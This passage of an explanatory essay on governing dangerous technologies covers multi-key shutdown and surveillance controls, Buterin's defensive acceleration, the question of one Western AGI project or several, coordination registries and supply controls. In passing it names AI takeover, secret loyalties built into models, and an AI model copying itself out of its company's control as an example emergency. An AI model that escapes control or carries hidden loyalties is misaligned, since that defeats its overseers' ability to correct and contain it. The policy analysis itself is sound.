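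Finke describes another version, in which treaty members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any member can halt development by withholding its key. Both versions work only for activities that depend on something people can keep withholding. A data centre whose chips require weekly permission can be shut down, but nobody could switch off a mirror bacterium that had already escaped. Buterin calls his scheme a stopgap, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

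### Surveillance with several keys

Bostrom suggests a similar safeguard for surveillance systems, requiring several independent bodies to approve any use. The system would also hide identities and other details, showing officials only the information they legitimately needed. These safeguards might reduce the danger of tyranny in premise 5. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental technical barrier to this, but he does not say how likely anyone is to achieve it in practice.

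Requiring multiple keys need not make the system slow. Suppose each key holder independently has a 90% chance of consenting promptly to a justified search and a 10% chance of consenting to an abusive one. If there are three holders and all must agree, 73% of justified searches go ahead promptly, along with 0.1% of abusive ones. If there are nine holders and any five are enough, the figures are 99.9% and 0.09%. The larger group is about as good at preventing abuse and much less likely to cause delay.

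But the nine would have to be independent. American investigators need an order from a special court to tap a suspected spy's telephone. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve the tap first and apply for the order within seven days. Between 1979 and 2012 the court rejected 11 of about 33,900 applications. The need to apply may have discouraged weak requests, but the judges normally heard only the government's side. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the court had also approved the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records.

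Encryption can prevent officials from reading stored recordings without the keys, but a ruler who controls the cameras could still install new software that needs no keys. For this design to work, the parties that share permission would also have to share control of the equipment.

### Defence in place of agreement

Buterin's larger programme aims to reduce how often the world needs global agreement. He calls it d/acc, for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. Governments, companies and volunteers would speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, secure software and clean indoor air, and favour those that do not give more power to a central authority. If defences were good enough, premise 1 would be false for more dangers.

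Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Sewage monitoring helps detect outbreaks early, air filters slow them, and pocket devices warn people when the virus is present. Sixty per cent of people respond by wearing masks and staying at home if infected, and the disease dies out. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others and filters halve that to 1.5. If 60% of people then take precautions that prevent 60% of the infections they would have caused, the average falls to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks. This works even if the other 40% refuse, whereas a single refusal can defeat a ban on mirror bacteria. But if each person would normally infect six others, the same measures leave the average at 1.92 and the outbreak grows.

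People already use some of these defences, including sewage monitoring and air filtration. Such defences are often hard to fund, because everyone benefits from, for example, an open vaccine design whether or not they contributed to it. Buterin has worked on ways to fund such projects, but admits that one method, which rewards projects with many small donors, tends to become a popularity contest.

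Bostrom proposed a similar principle, differential technological development, under which people would also delay the most dangerous technologies. He points out that changing the order of inventions is not enough if destruction remains much easier than protection, or still has the advantage once both technologies are mature. Mirror bacteria may be such a case, because filters and masks could protect some people but not forests. Defence also does little about a deliberate nuclear first strike, and a country with a good missile shield might even be tempted to launch one.

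AI raises a different difficulty because time may be short. Buterin was most convinced by the criticism that good defences might take decades, while superintelligent AI might arrive within about six years. He proposes the hardware stop in reply. An 80,000 Hours interview with Buterin describes a worse case, in which one developer makes a sudden leap, uses it to make every further improvement first, and takes over. Rivals could then no longer restrain one another by staying roughly level.

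### One Western AI project or several

Some plans for governing AI would merge the West's competing efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at almost any intellectual task. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which describes itself as a rough research note, examines whether this would be wise, considering racing, information security and the concentration of power.

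A merger would end the race between Western companies, which tempts them to neglect safety. But regulation could also slow that race, and teams inside one project might still compete. Rivalry also has some benefits, because it gives companies reason to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them appear responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power could lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to pause when the systems became dangerous. But a single project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might also merge its own efforts in response, or try to slow the Americans by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it harder to order a pause.

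A single merged project would have fewer security systems for spies to break into, and the government would probably protect it better. It would also be a more tempting target, and attackers might start earlier. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies would. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop small groups from stealing a dangerous model than to stop China, which has the skill to try and would have a stronger motive.

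The clearest effect of a single project is that it would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the expertise and incentive to expose wrongdoing, such as a secret loyalty built into its systems. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would fall further behind. It would also work more closely with the American government, because a president can oversee one project far more easily than five. The law could impose checks on it, but Forethought doubts that they would last once the project was very powerful. Somebody could reverse the policy that imposed them, and a monopoly doesn't have to sell good products to survive, as competing companies do.

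Forethought very tentatively thinks that a merger would probably do more harm than good, because of the danger of concentrated power. It gives several ways this view could be wrong. For example, it might be that only a single project would be secure enough, or regulators might fail to slow the race between companies. Forethought also puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, a lower estimate than many others give.

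Whether a merger reduces overall risk may depend on how likely an AI takeover is without it. Suppose a merger would cut the chance of takeover by a tenth and raise the chance of permanent dictatorship by two percentage points. If the chance of takeover started at 10%, the merger would remove one percentage point of risk and add two, but at 50% it would remove five and add two. So people who agree about a merger's effects can still disagree about whether to have one.

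Forethought does not think a merger is inevitable either. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. Forethought also expects the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement to matter more than the number of projects. A single project could be restricted to the first stage of training and to safety tests, and required to share models almost as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Several projects could continue under a central body whose approval they would need before training much more capable systems. The law that Amodei outlined in November 2026 is closer to the second arrangement. It would let officials block projects without making them the sole developer, so a corrupt official could use that power to stop a safe project but not to take control of a powerful one.

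### Beginning with the willing

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies and governments should start with partial arrangements because rivalry and mistrust make a global regime unrealistic for now. Mengesha considers an imperfect mechanism adopted soon better than a perfect one adopted later, particularly when institutions still have to learn how to respond.

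Mengesha proposes a registry of plans. A public authority would describe possible emergencies, such as an AI model copying itself out of a company's control. Companies, regulators and operators of power grids and other vital systems would each state in advance what would make them act and what they would do. They might also deposit money they would lose if they failed to act. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts in the plans. Two countries or a few companies could begin, and others could join later if their procedures were compatible.

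The registry could help in an assurance game, where each side would cooperate if it expected the others to. Mengesha cites experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which people contributed much less to preventing a catastrophe when they did not know exactly where the danger point lay. A registry would reduce uncertainty about what others would do as they approached that point, though not about where it lies. Participants could still file plans they did not intend to follow, or treat paperwork as preparation. The registry is also meant for cases where prevention has failed, so it offers little against a catastrophe that leaves no time to respond.

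Rivals can lose little by sharing some safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange information about aviation safety. Such research may make agreement easier later, though it does not commit anyone to slow down.

Starting with a few countries could also make it harder to bring in the rest. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) criticises "small cliques" that set exclusive standards, and calls for the United Nations to have the central role. A country that had no part in writing the rules may see them as a way to hold it back. The founders of a partial agreement could reduce this suspicion by publishing the conditions for joining and giving newcomers a say in later changes, although each new veto would slow those changes.

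### When one outsider is enough

A partial agreement can reduce a danger even when a single actor could cause it. Suppose 20 laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of creating a dangerous organism within a decade. The chance that at least one does so is 64%. If 19 of them stop, it falls to 5%.

Almost all of that improvement would disappear if researchers and money moved from the other 19 laboratories to the last one and raised its chance to 60%. Partial agreement therefore works best when the outsider is careless or only mildly interested, and worst when it is determined. A cautious majority that publishes its methods before stopping could even help the outsider finish the work.

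Supply controls can constrain outsiders without their consent. The companies that make specialised laboratory equipment or advanced chips are in relatively few countries, and those countries could block sales to anyone who rejected inspections. Bostrom notes that this fails when the ingredients are already widely available, like the glass, metal and batteries in his imagined bomb. The controls also weaken as outsiders learn to make their own equipment.

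When supply controls work, they gain time, but the value of that time depends on whether anyone can build a defence before it runs out. Ten years of restricted chip sales would help a great deal if AI developers could learn to make their systems reliable in eight. Mirror bacteria are a harder problem because nobody is likely to find a way to protect every wild plant and animal, so suppliers would have to indefinitely prevent every outsider from making the bacteria.
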